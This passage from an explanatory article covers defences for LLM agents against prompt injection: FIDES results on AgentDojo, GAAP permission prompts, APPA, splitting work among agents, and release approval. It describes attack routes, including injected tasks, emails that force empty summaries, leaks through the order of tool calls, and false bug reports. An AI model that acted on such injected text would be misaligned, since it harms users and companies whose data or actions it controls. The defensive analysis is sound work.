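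If the model needs to know something about a hidden issue, it can ask an isolated model a question and restrict the form of the answer. For example, the question "Does this issue concern the billing code?" might allow only yes or no. As with restricted messages between agents, the stranger can influence the answer but can't put an instruction in it, so the company could write a policy that lets the agent act on the answer. Each such question gives the stranger more influence, so the policy also has to depend on how many the agent asks.

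Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on.

That zero depends on the labels. The researchers labeled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it wrongly labeled bug reports as trusted, FIDES would let the stranger's text into the plan.

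The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed with no attacker present:

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Adding the checks to an ordinary agent cut its average success rate across the four environments from 84% to 42%. FIDES raised this to 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, partly because o1 was better at handling variables. Today's models would probably do better.

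A better model still couldn't complete every task, because the policy requires some refusals. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Once the agent has read the untrusted file, the integrity rule forbids the payment. In about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right action depends on data the agent must read first. The restricted answers could help with some of these tasks, but Costa and colleagues left those answers out of the experiment.

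FIDES also doesn't prevent every attack on its data. An email can make the isolated model return an empty summary, which the agent will then send to the right person. An observer may also learn something about secret data from the order in which the agent uses its tools. Stopping such leaks would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

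### Building the policy by asking the user

FIDES needs someone to write the policy beforehand. GAAP, which Stanley and colleagues built in 2026, asks the user for permissions as they are needed. Suppose a user asks her agent to check her in for a flight. GAAP keeps her passport number in a separate store, with a label. Before the agent sends the number to the airline, GAAP asks her whether the airline may have it and saves her answer for next time.

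GAAP also records that the airline now has her passport number. If she later tells the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend, GAAP treats the confirmation as if it might contain the number. It can then prompt her about the number itself, so she doesn't have to work out what the confirmation might reveal.

In Stanley and colleagues' tests, GAAP blocked every attack that tried to disclose private data and reduced the task completion rate by at most 10%. Unlike CaMeL, it lets an agent revise its plan after seeing a result and doesn't require the user's prompt to be trustworthy. It could therefore, in principle, catch a phishing prompt that the user had pasted in.

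For the coding agent, GAAP would prompt the user to decide whether the contents of `discounts.md` may go to the public. This is easier to judge than SOPGuard's warning, which named only the two websites. But users who approve prompts out of habit may still decide wrongly. A saved answer also covers later disclosures of the same item to the same recipient, including any that an attacker requests.

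GAAP protects only confidentiality, so a manipulated agent could still delete the user's files. It also needs a description of each tool that specifies who receives the data. For example, saving a file to cloud storage reveals it to the storage company, while emailing it reveals it to the email provider and the recipient. Stanley and colleagues hope that volunteers will build a shared library of these descriptions. They consider coding agents harder to cover because such agents often write their own shell scripts, which can't be described in advance.

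*APPA* (2026) lets a company start running a system before it has labelled every tool. It tracks which data came from the unlabelled tools, and its checks remain conservative until someone supplies the missing labels.

### Splitting the job and releasing a reply

The company could lose less useful work by dividing the agent's job among several agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a model of the system, without running any language models, to analyse how the number and arrangement of agents affect the work lost to these rules. It finds that giving sensitive tools only to specific agents can reduce that loss.

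One agent could answer public issues using only the website's code. Another could read both repositories but write only to the company's internal tracker. The first agent's replies would need no special permission, because it never has any private data. If the fault were in the billing code, the second agent would explain it to the engineers, and one of them could decide what to tell the public.

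That decision needs its own safeguard, since an attacker might try to change the text after the engineer approves it. *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release to the exact text, its sources and its destination, and makes it valid only once. If the agent changed a word, the engineer would have to approve the reply again. The engineer also has to read the text carefully, but only for the few replies that draw on private code.

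### False information without a command

Suppose the stranger's issue contains no instructions, but falsely reports that large orders show the wrong total because of a check that rejects negative quantities. Without the check, a customer could order minus one kettle and receive a refund.

If a stranger's bug report suggests the wrong cause, a detector may find nothing suspicious, because honest bug reports also suggest causes. ScopeGate would approve a comment on the right issue. If the plan is to read the report and explain the fault, CaMeL would follow that plan exactly, and the explanation could repeat the stranger's mistake. The confidentiality rule doesn't apply, since the claim is already public.

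The company could require every value in a consequential action to come from a trusted source. Costa and colleagues mention this stricter rule as a way to stop altered summaries. But an agent that can't use anything strangers write can't investigate their bug reports. Better training may not solve the problem, because Fei and colleagues' mathematical limit applies whenever false reports look much like genuine ones.

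Labels are still useful here because they can show an engineer which part of an explanation came from the stranger. The engineer can then test the claim by placing a large order in a copy of the shop, once with the check and once without it.
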